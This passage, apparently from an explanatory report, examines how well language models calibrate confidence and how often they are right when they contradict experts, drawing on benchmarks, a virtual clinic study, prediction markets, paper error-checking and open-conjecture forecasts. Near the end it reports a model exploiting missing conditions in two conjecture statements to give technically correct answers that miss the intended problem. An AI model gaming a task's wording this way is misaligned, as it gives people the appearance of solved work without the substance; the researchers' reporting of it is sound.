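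Psychologists documented this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people in the 1970s. Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chance. For an 80-year-old man, a good guess is almost certain to be within 20 years, but for a young woman, even a good guess is very unlikely to be within one year.

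The models were overconfident when the margin was one year, with an average stated confidence of 34.2% and an accuracy of 9.6%. They were underconfident when it was 20 years, with an average stated confidence of 80.5% and an accuracy of 92.0%. From the hardest version (one year) to the easiest (20 years), their accuracy rose by 82 percentage points, but their confidence rose by only 46.

Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast each model's overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A score of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy does, and a score of about 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.996, with an average confidence of 79.8% and an accuracy of 53.0%. The six chat models averaged 0.73, but most of them date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The five reasoning models, all from 2025, averaged 0.17. Their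 average confidence was 53.5%, almost the same as their accuracy of 54.2%.

That is a good result, but LifeEval is an unusually easy test of self-assessment because the difficulty is stated in the question. A model only has to notice that one year is a narrow margin. When a model misreads a clinical trial or misses a step in a proof, the question contains no such clue.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on questions of that kind. He built a folder of invented finance and insurance documents and wrote 41 questions that require connecting facts from several documents. Each model answered each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder. He also gave most of the models an easy quiz on reading charts. The table shows average stated confidence and accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's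 Claude Fable 5. The averages for the document questions come from combining the confidence bands that Sánchez reports.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol: confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Fable 5: confidence | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart quiz | 98% | 97% | 89% | 97% |
| Relevant documents only | 99% | 83% | 92% | 89% |
| Whole folder | 98% | 79% | 88% | 81% |

Neither model's average confidence changed much as the questions got harder. GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on the quiz only because the quiz was easy enough to justify 98% confidence. On the document questions, it rated nearly every answer at 90% or higher. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but only about 82% were right. Fable 5 was underconfident on the quiz and moderately overconfident with the whole folder, but its confidence varied more. With only the relevant documents, it was right on 95% of the answers it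 rated at 90% or higher and 65% of those it rated in the 80s.

The gap between confidence and accuracy was widest on the questions that needed the most steps. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol got every two-step question right but only two-thirds of the five-step questions. It gave every answer in that condition at least 90% confidence, so it was overconfident by 23 points or more on the five-step questions. With the whole folder, it sometimes used up its search budget and had to answer from what it had found so far. This should have made it less confident, but it had almost no effect. The model gave 90% confidence or more to at least 20 of these 25 answers, and only 11 of the 25 were right.

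Sánchez's figures probably overstate the gap, because his automatic grader marked some right answers wrong for using a different form, such as a date written another way. Together, the six models he tested gave at least 80% confidence to 72% of their wrong answers, but that share fell to about half under a provisional regrading. The test is also small and comes from a single author at a company. It asks the same 41 questions three times, so the 123 trials aren't independent. Grading errors are less likely to explain the contrast between the two models, because the same grader scored both.

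### How recent models compare

The ConfidenceBench team wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private to keep them out of training data. The questions are split evenly among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and the nearly unknowable facts described above. Fifteen models answered every question three times, giving their confidence in each answer as a percentage. One volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and a minute for each.

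The table compares each model's Brier score, where lower is better, with the score it would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For a model that is right 76% of the time, that score is 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. If the model's Brier score is no lower, its individual confidence values are no more useful to a reader than its average accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
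|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models did much better than they would have by giving every answer the same confidence, so their percentages helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, which shows that overconfidence isn't inevitable. The volunteer did as well as the best models despite lower accuracy, but one person can't represent people in general. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models didn't always beat older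 ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, had by far the worst score. It was also the model that used only three confidence values in Burleigh's grading study, so its confidence was uninformative in two unrelated tasks.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that 200 multiple-choice questions in English may not represent other subjects or longer answers. Their benchmark also includes many questions on which a model has an obvious reason to doubt itself, such as having to recall the fifth word of a chapter. A dissent usually comes with reasons that seem to support it.

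Wrong but confident disagreement with experts could do the most immediate harm in medicine, but the largest of these studies in that field is already out of date, since it tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Omar (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 1,965 questions in five specialties, made up of 655 licensing exam questions and two rewordings of each. Average confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. GPT-4o had the largest difference, 5.4 points, and one small model was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Less accurate models also tended to be more confident, so trusting the more confident of two models would often have meant picking the worse one. The best models no longer show this weakness on ConfidenceBench, but it contains no medical questions. Several models lost points for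 failing to abstain on Ashoka University's radiology benchmark, which suggests that the problem hadn't disappeared from medicine by 2026.

### When human judges disagree

A model with good self-assessment should report less confidence on questions where qualified people disagree, since either at least some of the experts are wrong or the question is partly a matter of judgement. Two studies tested whether models do this and got different results.

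In Burleigh's study, three trained graders decided whether a student's conversation with a chatbot about a mathematics problem met a given criterion. They agreed unanimously on 1,887 of the 2,100 decisions and split two to one on the other 213. All three small models were less confident on the split decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence averaged 0.909 on the unanimous decisions and 0.833 on the split ones, and it also tended to be lower on decisions that took the graders longer.

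Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, studied 142,658 online comments that groups of raters had labeled as toxic or not. He tested an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its confidence had almost no relation to how much the raters disagreed. When he used low confidence to identify the quarter of comments with the most disagreement, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The model was often surest about sarcastic comments that divided the raters. In a sample of ordinary comments, those it gave a 97% probability of being toxic had been called toxic by only 49% of their raters on average.

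If Haiku's confidence values followed roughly bell-shaped curves, the gap in its confidence between unanimous and split decisions would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.8. So the studies found opposite results, and not just because they used different measures.

The kind of disagreement may explain part of it. Burleigh's graders applied a written criterion and split mainly on borderline cases, where a student had half explained an idea, and a model can detect that an explanation is incomplete. Yadav's raters judged how offensive a remark was. People who fully understand a sarcastic insult can still disagree about that, so the comment may contain nothing unclear for a model to detect.

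Models also differ in how well their confidence identifies disagreement. On a subset of 435 comments, Yadav found that the confidence of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight general language model, did so only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58). Two specialised toxicity detectors trained on comments from the same collection reached 0.75 and 0.77. They had learned from examples how often raters objected to each kind of remark, which suggests that a model needs to have seen people disagree about something before its confidence reflects that disagreement. Yadav compared 14 leading models on only 56 comments, and only on whether they classified them correctly, so his study doesn't show whether the strongest models' confidence identifies disagreement better.

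He found a partial remedy for the cheap model. He asked it six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was an insult or a threat, and measured how uncertain the answers were. This measure detected disagreement with an AUROC of 0.75. On a second collection, about hate speech, the AUROC fell to 0.52, so the method would need testing on a new subject before anyone relied on it.

Burleigh found that Haiku's confidence fell by about 8 points on the split decisions, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.209. Its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones dropped from an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.620. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority, which may itself be mistaken when the graders split two to one, and this makes any confidence rating look less accurate. Even so, Haiku's percentages would have been a useful guide where the experts agreed and of little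 use where they didn't.

### What follows for a dissenting model

None of these studies isolated cases where a model knowingly contradicted most experts, or checked who was right in those cases. Any conclusion about such cases is therefore an inference, and it assumes that they occur mostly on hard or contested questions. That seems likely, because the model and the experts usually give the same correct answer on easy questions.

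In the earlier example of 1,000 hard questions, the model was right on half of them but in only 30% of its disagreements with the experts. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated on easy questions, and its overconfidence grows with difficulty at the rates Michael and colleagues measured in LifeEval. It would then state about 58% confidence on the hard questions at the rate for 2025 reasoning models, and about 87% at the rate for older chat models.

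| | Stated confidence | Right on hard questions | Right when it disagrees with experts | Total overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 58% | 50% | 30% | 28 points |
| Chat model | 87% | 50% | 30% | 57 points |

The hard-easy effect accounts for 8 points of the gap for the reasoning model and 37 for the chat model. The other 20 points come from the disagreement itself, which lowers the odds of being right even for a perfectly calibrated model. If a reasoning model's confidence responds to difficulty on real questions as weakly as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in the document test, its hard-easy effect would be closer to the chat model's.

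The inference fails when a question is hard for the experts but easy for the model. If the model's dissent depends on a long calculation that specialists had never done, and the model did it correctly with a computer program, the question is among those on which models are accurate and often underconfident. A reader can test for this by giving the model ten or twenty similar problems with known answers and comparing its average confidence with its score.

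## What happened when disagreements were checked

Measuring how often a model is right when experts contradict it requires cases where the two disagreed and something later settled the matter, such as an election result, a recalculation or a panel of reviewers. Tests on problems with known answers show only how often the model is right in general. Across collections of such disagreements, the share in which the model was right ranged from a fifth to more than four fifths, depending mostly on how firmly the experts held their view and which disagreements the researchers counted.

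### Models against a panel of economists

Gürdal and Torul's study contains more than 5,000 disagreements between models and economists, but nobody has settled who was right. The 15 models matched the economists' most common vote on 45.2% (Grok 4.1) to 64.6% (Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the 885 propositions. The models' average confidence was 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists.

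All 15 models were overconfident, GPT-5.2 by 4 percentage points and Grok 4.1 by 39. Grok 4.1's confidence averaged 8.4 out of 10. If the confidence values are treated as probabilities of matching, 13 of the 15 models have a Brier score above 0.25, so they would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

Many of the one-step misses come from a difference in style, since the economists chose "Strongly Agree" in 13.1% of their votes and the models in 0.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more than one step from the panel on about 30 propositions, and Grok 4.1 on about 195. Grok 4.1 chose "Disagree" on 43.7% of the propositions, compared with 11.6% of the economists' votes.

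The models matched the panel less often when the economists disagreed with one another. In the most contested groups of questions, particularly in finance and macroeconomics, match rates fell sharply, to below 40% in some groups, while the models' confidence stayed high. Some of the drop in match rates is unavoidable, because a nearly even vote has no obvious winner. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 25 points out of 100 for each one-step increase in the spread (standard deviation) of the economists' votes, but Grok 4.1's fell by only 7.

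On the most divisive third of the propositions, some models' confidence still helped to predict a match. Each extra point on the ten-point confidence scale was associated with a match rate about 17 percentage points higher for Grok 4, 12 for GPT-4o and 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the difference was less than half a percentage point. When either of these last two models contradicts economists on a contested question, a reader therefore learns almost nothing from its confidence.

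Pairs of models gave the same answer on 69.4% of the propositions on average, compared with 39.1% for pairs of economists. On the most contested third of the propositions, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models from different companies agreed nearly as often as models from the same company, so if three models reject the economists' view, that is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

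Models may also agree with the panel partly because its votes are public and may have been in their training data. Gürdal and Torul compared errors on questions from just before and just after each model's training cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by about a fifth of a step at the cutoff, while Claude 3 Haiku's didn't change detectably.

A benchmark that scores models on how often they match experts can record an improvement even when the models have become less accurate. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared models' forecasts of companies' earnings per share with those of professional analysts, and both with the earnings the companies later reported. The models' own forecasts fell within the analysts' range 41.1% of the time. When the researchers gave the models the analysts' consensus as an anchor, that share rose to 59.5%, but the forecasts' average error against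 the reported earnings also rose.

### Medical advice in a virtual clinic

A doctor's disagreement with software is easier to check than an economist's vote, because other doctors can review the record of the visit. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) reports such a review of 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. The software, made by the company K Health, combines several smaller machine-learning models, trained on health records, with rules from medical guidelines. It is not a language model. It questioned each patient by chat, read the patient's medical record, and then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and could scroll down to read the suggestions, though nobody knows how often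 physicians did.

The software and the physician differed in 199 visits. Two experienced physicians independently rated both sets of recommendations in these visits and in a sample of the others, on a scale from "optimal" to "potentially harmful". A third reviewer joined when their ratings were far apart, which happened in more than half of the 199. Across all 461 visits, weighted to correct for the sampling, the reviewers rated the software's advice higher in 20.8%, the physician's higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in the rest. The software's advice was thus rated higher in 65% of the visits where the ratings differed. Zeltzer and colleagues also examined 111 cases in which the software and the physician differed and the reviewers found a serious fault in at least one. The software did better in 71 of them and the physician in 40.

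The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the software, because the two sets were in different formats. K Health paid for the study and its employees took part in the review, so the reviewers had the opportunity and a possible motive to favour the software. The study also did not track whether patients did better on one set of recommendations than on the other.

The study shows how shared errors can affect a disagreement. The software's advice was optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. If the two had fallen short independently, the software would have given the optimal advice in 62% of the visits where only one side did. The actual figure was 68%, because both fell short in 14% of visits, nearly twice as many as independence would predict.

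For urinary symptoms, reviewers preferred the software in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%, and for vaginal symptoms reviewers preferred each equally often. When the software did better, the most common reason was that the physician had skipped a test or treated without one, such as a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections. Physicians often did better when they learned something on the video call that the chat had missed, such as a change in the patient's story or a visible sign of a different condition. They were also better at avoiding unnecessary emergency department referrals.

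In most of these cases the software disagreed with one doctor and often agreed with the profession's own guidelines, so it wasn't dissenting from the profession. An expert panel that rates advice partly by whether it follows guidelines could hardly give software credit for correctly rejecting a guideline.

The software also gave its full advice only when it was sufficiently confident. When the chance that a patient needed emergency care was neither clearly high nor clearly low, it withheld its other recommendations, which excluded 133 of the 639 visits with complete records. The 65% therefore applies only to the remaining visits, which the software had selected itself. The reviewers didn't rate what it would have advised in the excluded 133, so the study can't show whether its advice was better when it was more confident.

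### Forecasts against prediction markets

Forecasts are the cleanest test because the event happens after the model has answered and shows who was right. The model's forecast is usually compared with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs. If a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents, the implied chance of the event is about 40%. Market prices combine the opinions of many traders who have money at stake, and they are often more accurate than polls and expert panels.

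Suppose the market gives an event a 40% chance and a model gives it 80%. A reader can combine the two by starting at the market's price $q$ and moving a fraction $w$ of the way to the model's forecast $p$:

$$b = q + w(p-q)$$

The fraction $w$ is the weight that the model earns. With a weight of 0.33, the reader in this example should move from 40% to 53%. Let $B_q$ and $B_p$ be the Brier scores of the market and the model over many past questions, and let $D$ be the average of $(p-q)^2$, the squared gap between them. The weight that gives the lowest Brier score on those questions is

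$$w^* = \frac12 + \frac{B_q - B_p}{2D}$$

or zero or one if the formula goes outside that range. If the market and the model are equally accurate, each gets half the weight. A less accurate model still earns some weight if its Brier score is worse than the market's by less than $D$, because its errors then differ enough from the market's to cancel some of them.

The *AIA Forecaster* (2025) technical report estimated this weight for a system built from language models. The system runs ten forecasts of each question with its own web searches, has another model resolve their differences with further searches, and applies a statistical correction. The researchers tested it on two sets of questions:

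| Questions | Model's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Weight on model | Brier score of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 heavily traded markets, five dates each | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| 76 market questions from the ForecastBench benchmark | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but combining its forecasts with the price still improved on the price alone. The scores and the system's weight in that combination imply that its forecasts and the price typically differed by about 21 points. The weight is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the system saw the market price before it answered, so its weight of 0.87 (interval 0.42 to 1.00) doesn't measure what its own judgement adds to the price. Blending in the market a second time made the forecasts slightly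 worse. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, still better than the market's 0.097.

A newer test with newer models, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), found less. In September 2026, the researchers collected 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Every two days, they saved what four commercial search services returned for each question. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results in order to four language models, without the market price. All four models were less accurate than the market. The price alone had a Brier score of 0.176, while blends that gave the models a weight of 0.2 and 0.5 scored 0.179 and 0.189. If these blends were plain weighted averages, the best weight must have been below 0.1, because the Brier score of such an average is a parabola in the models' weight and was already higher at 0.2 than at zero.

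The two results may differ because search results can reveal the outcomes of past events. When researchers test a model on past events, they tell the search service to return only pages dated before the forecast. Tao and colleagues reran their own queries after the events and found that, for up to 92% of the questions, the search results almost stated the outcome despite the date filters. For example, a publisher can rewrite a match preview as a report of the score but keep the original date.

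Such leaks could make any earlier system look more accurate than it was, but they probably don't explain the AIA result. *AIA Forecaster* estimated that 1.65% of its search results revealed later information. On ForecastBench, removing every response flagged by its leak detector changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. System design may matter more. The AIA system runs its own searches, whereas the models in *ForecastGym* read a fixed set of results. Where those models fell furthest behind the market, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Switching to another search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

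Without search, the models do much worse. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared each model's forecasts with prices on Manifold, another prediction market, on the day the model's training data ended, so traders had no later news to draw on. Every model's Brier score was still 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's.

A blending weight is an average over all questions, including many on which the model and the market nearly agree. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, looked at large disagreements separately. They gave ten models 150 Kalshi questions at five points between opening and closing, and withheld the price. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 of its 750 forecasts. The table shows how often the outcome fell on Claude's side of the price. This means that the event happened when Claude's forecast was above the price, or didn't happen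 when it was below.

| Market's probability for the likelier outcome | Large disagreements | Outcome on Claude's side | Claude's Brier score compared with the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 68 | 80.9% | 48% lower |
| 60–70% | 52 | 65.4% | 17% lower |
| Over 90% | 81 | 19.8% | 72% higher |

Lee and colleagues give no win rate for the remaining 102, where the market's probability was between 70% and 90%. Claude was right in about 105 of the 201 disagreements in the table, or 52%. That average would be a poor guide to any single disagreement, because the rate in the top row is four times the rate in the bottom row.

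In the top row, the traders had no firm view for Claude to contradict. The bottom row is closer to dissent, but it includes cases where both expected the same outcome and Claude was only less sure of it, such as a price of 95% and a forecast of 70%. These disagreements were still informative. If prices above 90% are accurate, the unlikely outcome should occur less than 10% of the time, but it occurred in about 20% of these cases. Claude's forecast was at least 20 points from the price in each case, so the actual rate lay between the two, and Claude had usually moved too far from the price.

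These figures are rougher than they look. Lee and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The same question can appear in the table up to five times, so the 68 cases in the top row are not 68 separate events. Even if they were, the 95% interval would run from about 72% to 90%. The models also searched past news with a date filter, which could have let later information through. But widespread leaks would have helped Claude most just before a question closed, when its Brier score was 83% higher (worse) than the market's. At the first checkpoint, just after opening, it was 17% lower. Early prices may come from few traders and leave out public information that a model can find, while late prices reflect most of it.

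A model can be on the right side of a disagreement and still be badly overconfident. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example in which the market price implies a 50% chance of an event, the model forecasts 90%, and the true chance is 60%. Betting with the model makes money on average because the price is too low. But the model's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25, because 90% is further from the truth than 50% is. Profit is therefore a poor guide to whether to believe a model's probability. Gu and colleagues also cite a leaderboard on which every AI trading agent lost money, although several forecast more accurately than the market.

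Models do better against people than against markets. On a 498-question version of ForecastBench, the *AIA Forecaster* system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster, a person with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111. The difference was not statistically significant. A July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, suggested that AI systems had become as accurate as superforecasters on the benchmark. That September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time. If a model and a group of superforecasters are equally accurate, the formula gives each half the weight when they disagree.

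The tournament result is weaker evidence than the benchmark. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head contests. Most questions in both tournaments and benchmarks are about whether an event will happen by a given date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Many disputes between a model and experts are also conditional, since they concern what a treatment or policy would do.

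### Mistakes in published papers

A model that reports an error in a published paper disagrees with its authors and the reviewers who approved it. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. One copy of the model searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty proof steps and tables that didn't match the text. A second copy rechecked each reported mistake to remove false alarms. The checker found at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper.

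The researchers then reviewed all 316 mistakes the checker reported in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To find out how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. It found 60% of them on average.

One confirmed mistake was a paper's statement that a dataset had 30 million pairs, when it had about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training. Another was in a proof that two graphs are the same whenever a function gives them the same output. The proof relies on the function preserving which node each value belongs to, but the function preserves only the collection of values. Anyone with the relevant background can confirm such mistakes in a few minutes once they are pointed out, and the researchers who made them would probably accept most of the corrections.

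Precision is lower for the claims that matter most. The checker marked some mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. It marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes this way, and the human reviewers agreed about 62 of them. Between 48% and 82% of its substantive claims were right, depending on how many of the 53 false alarms it had also marked as substantive. If a similar checker flags a paper's main result as wrong, a reader should expect it to be right between half and four fifths of the time, at best.

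The 83.2% precision may be too high because the people who confirmed the mistakes had built the checker and had to decide borderline cases. They also chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had reported something substantive, so the sample may contain more faulty papers than usual. This selection could have raised or lowered precision, since a paper could be included because of a real serious mistake or a serious false alarm.

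### Wrong answer keys

The same problem affects benchmarks, the tests researchers use to measure models. Experts write the answer key, and a model's answer that differs from it is marked wrong without anyone checking whether the key is right. As models improve, more of these apparent errors are mistakes in the key.

If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, its key is wrong on 50, and a model's errors are independent of the key's, a model that is right on 90% of the questions gives about 45 correct answers that the key marks as wrong. It also gives 95 wrong answers to questions with a correct key, so it is right in about a third of its disagreements with the key. A model that is right on 99% gives about 50 such correct answers and about 10 wrong ones, so it is right in 84% of its disagreements.

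The second model would score about 94%. If it reported 99% confidence on every question, it would look overconfident by five points, even though its confidence was exactly right. Grading errors in Sánchez's document test exaggerated overconfidence in the same way. Measurements of the strongest models' overconfidence on a benchmark are therefore uncertain by roughly the share of the benchmark's reference answers that are wrong.

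Auditors usually look for wrong answer keys by rechecking the questions that strong models miss. This is efficient because wrong keys are concentrated there, but it favours the models. Auditors correct the keys that wrongly marked the models' answers as incorrect and leave those that happen to match the models' mistakes. The corrected benchmark therefore slightly overstates how often the models are right. Auditors could estimate this overstatement by rechecking a random sample of the answers marked correct.

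### Why the rates differ

The settled cases give very different answers to the question of how often a dissenting model is right:

| Disagreement | Who or what settled it | Cases counted | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and a near-certain market | The event | Forecasts over 20 points from the price | 20% |
| K Health's software and one physician | Physicians who knew which advice was the software's | Confident recommendations with unequal ratings | 65% |
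| Claude Opus 4.5 and an evenly divided market | The event | Forecasts over 20 points from the price | 81% |
| GPT-5 and a published paper | The checker's developers | Mistakes reported in 60 selected papers | 83% |

The model's success rate depends less on how capable it is than on how much thought the experts had given to the disputed point. The hundredfold overstatement of a dataset's size was a slip that the paper's reviewers hadn't checked. The clinic's physicians had considered each case, but alone and in visits that averaged 18 minutes. When a market price is above 90%, many people have had the chance to bet against it and make a large profit if they were right, but few have done so. An objection that experts have already examined and rejected is like a bet against that market price. One that nobody seems to have raised could be like the correction to the dataset's size, unless the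 experts dismissed it so long ago that they no longer write about it.

The model's rate also depends on what counts as a disagreement. The 65% for the clinic covers only visits in which reviewers rated one recommendation better than the other, and leaves out those in which they rated different recommendations as equally good. Across all 199 visits with a difference, the software's advice was better in at most 48%, so that is the most often a patient could expect to gain by always preferring the software.

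The strongest selection happens before any researcher is involved, because people mostly publicise disagreements that the model seems to have won. Suppose a model contradicts 1,000 doctors and is right 100 times. If 30% of the patients it helped tell their story publicly and 1% of those it misled do, the public hears 30 successes and nine failures, and the model appears to be right 77% of the time when its real rate is 10%. Trading results have the same problem. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. A result that is known because of its high rank is weak evidence of how such systems usually perform. FutureSearch, which bets on questions where its AI gives a different probability from the market's, had gained a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 since June, but that covers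 only a few months.

None of the four rates in the table is broken down by the model's stated confidence, so they don't show how often a model was right when it contradicted experts with 90% confidence. The closest substitute is the size of the disagreement with a market. On near-certain markets, even forecasts at least 20 points from the price won only about one time in five.

For a model that contradicts a long-standing consensus, those markets are the closest match in the table. The comparison is probably too favorable to the model, because a price just above 90% implies many more upsets than a consensus that is right 99% of the time. If the model has instead found a specific, checkable mistake in a single paper, the 83% is a reasonable starting point, though a reader who can check the mistake directly hardly needs that figure.

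## Claims to have solved open problems

An open mathematical problem has no known answer to check against, but a proof can settle it more firmly than any panel of reviewers could. In 2026, AI companies claimed to have solved hundreds of open problems, and many of these claims didn't contradict any expert.

According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and most mathematicians expected it to be true. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Hundreds of research papers had relied on that hypothesis, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.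 If both claims are right, the first is a new result that experts expected, and only the second is a correct disagreement with them.

A claimed disproof of something experts believe deserves less trust than a claimed proof of it, even if the model is equally good at both. Suppose experts believe 1,000 conjectures, of which 950 are true, and a model finds a genuine proof for 20% of the true ones and a genuine disproof for 20% of the false ones. It also produces a faulty argument for the wrong conclusion on 2% of each. It then claims 191 proofs, of which 190 reach the right conclusion, and 29 disproofs, of which 10 (34%) do.

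### Forecasts on 100 conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues tested whether a model can predict which open problems it will solve. On 12 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes, and stated its probability of resolving each. The researchers had asked for problems that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two sessions, half of them obscure and half moderately well known.

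Until 1 September, copies of the model worked on all 100 problems using web search and computing tools, and other copies reviewed their work. The researchers accepted a solution only after a separate copy had checked it. Every accepted solution also has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

The researchers scored 87 of the 100 problems. They dropped two that the model had solved while drawing up the list and six that other people had already solved in published work, five of which the model had wrongly listed as open. They also dropped three that had no clear true-or-false answer as written and two where the model had exploited a missing condition in the question.

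One of these two concerned an equation with an adjustable number $a$. The question forgot to exclude $a = 0$, where any function satisfies the equation, and the model offered a simple function that met the stated conditions but contradicted the conjecture as written. The other concerned generalised surfaces made of overlapping sheets. The question left out the condition that each sheet count a whole number of times, and the model built a counterexample from sheets that count fractionally. Both answers were correct for the questions as written but did not resolve the conjectures that mathematicians care about.

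The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems:

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 10.3% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time, and its expected calibration error was 0.513. It was better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 0.75 or higher (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%).

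The evidence for the ranking is weaker than that figure suggests, because the nine successes aren't independent. One argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. When the researchers resampled the problems in related groups, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. Eight of the nine successes were among the obscure problems. The ninth, a moderately well-known conjecture, had a stated probability of 0.50, the lowest on the scale. The researchers also didn't fix how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it favoured, its forecasts were partly self-fulfilling.

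The model's typical mistake was to treat a reduction as a proof. A reduction shows that solving a smaller problem would solve the original one. The model gave a confidence of 0.85 to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the conjecture to whether two quantities have particular signs, but could not determine the signs. It also reduced its only problem at 0.90 to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

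These probabilities are forecasts of success made before the work began, so they don't show how sure the model was of a finished proof, which is what a reader needs to know when a model announces that a conjecture is false. The finished claims were much more reliable than the forecasts. The model produced 11 answers to the 92 problems that were still open when it made its forecasts. Nine solved the intended problem, and the other two correctly answered misstated versions. But these answers had already passed the other copies' review, and the researchers don't say how many drafts failed it or how confident the model would have been in each finished proof.

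### Recalibrating a stated probability

Recalibration replaces a model's stated confidence with its success rate in past cases where it stated similar confidence. Suppose the model gives 0.82 to a new conjecture of the same kind. It has given probabilities in the 0.80s to eight problems and solved three of them, so the recalibrated chance is 3/8, or 37.5%, less than half of what it stated.

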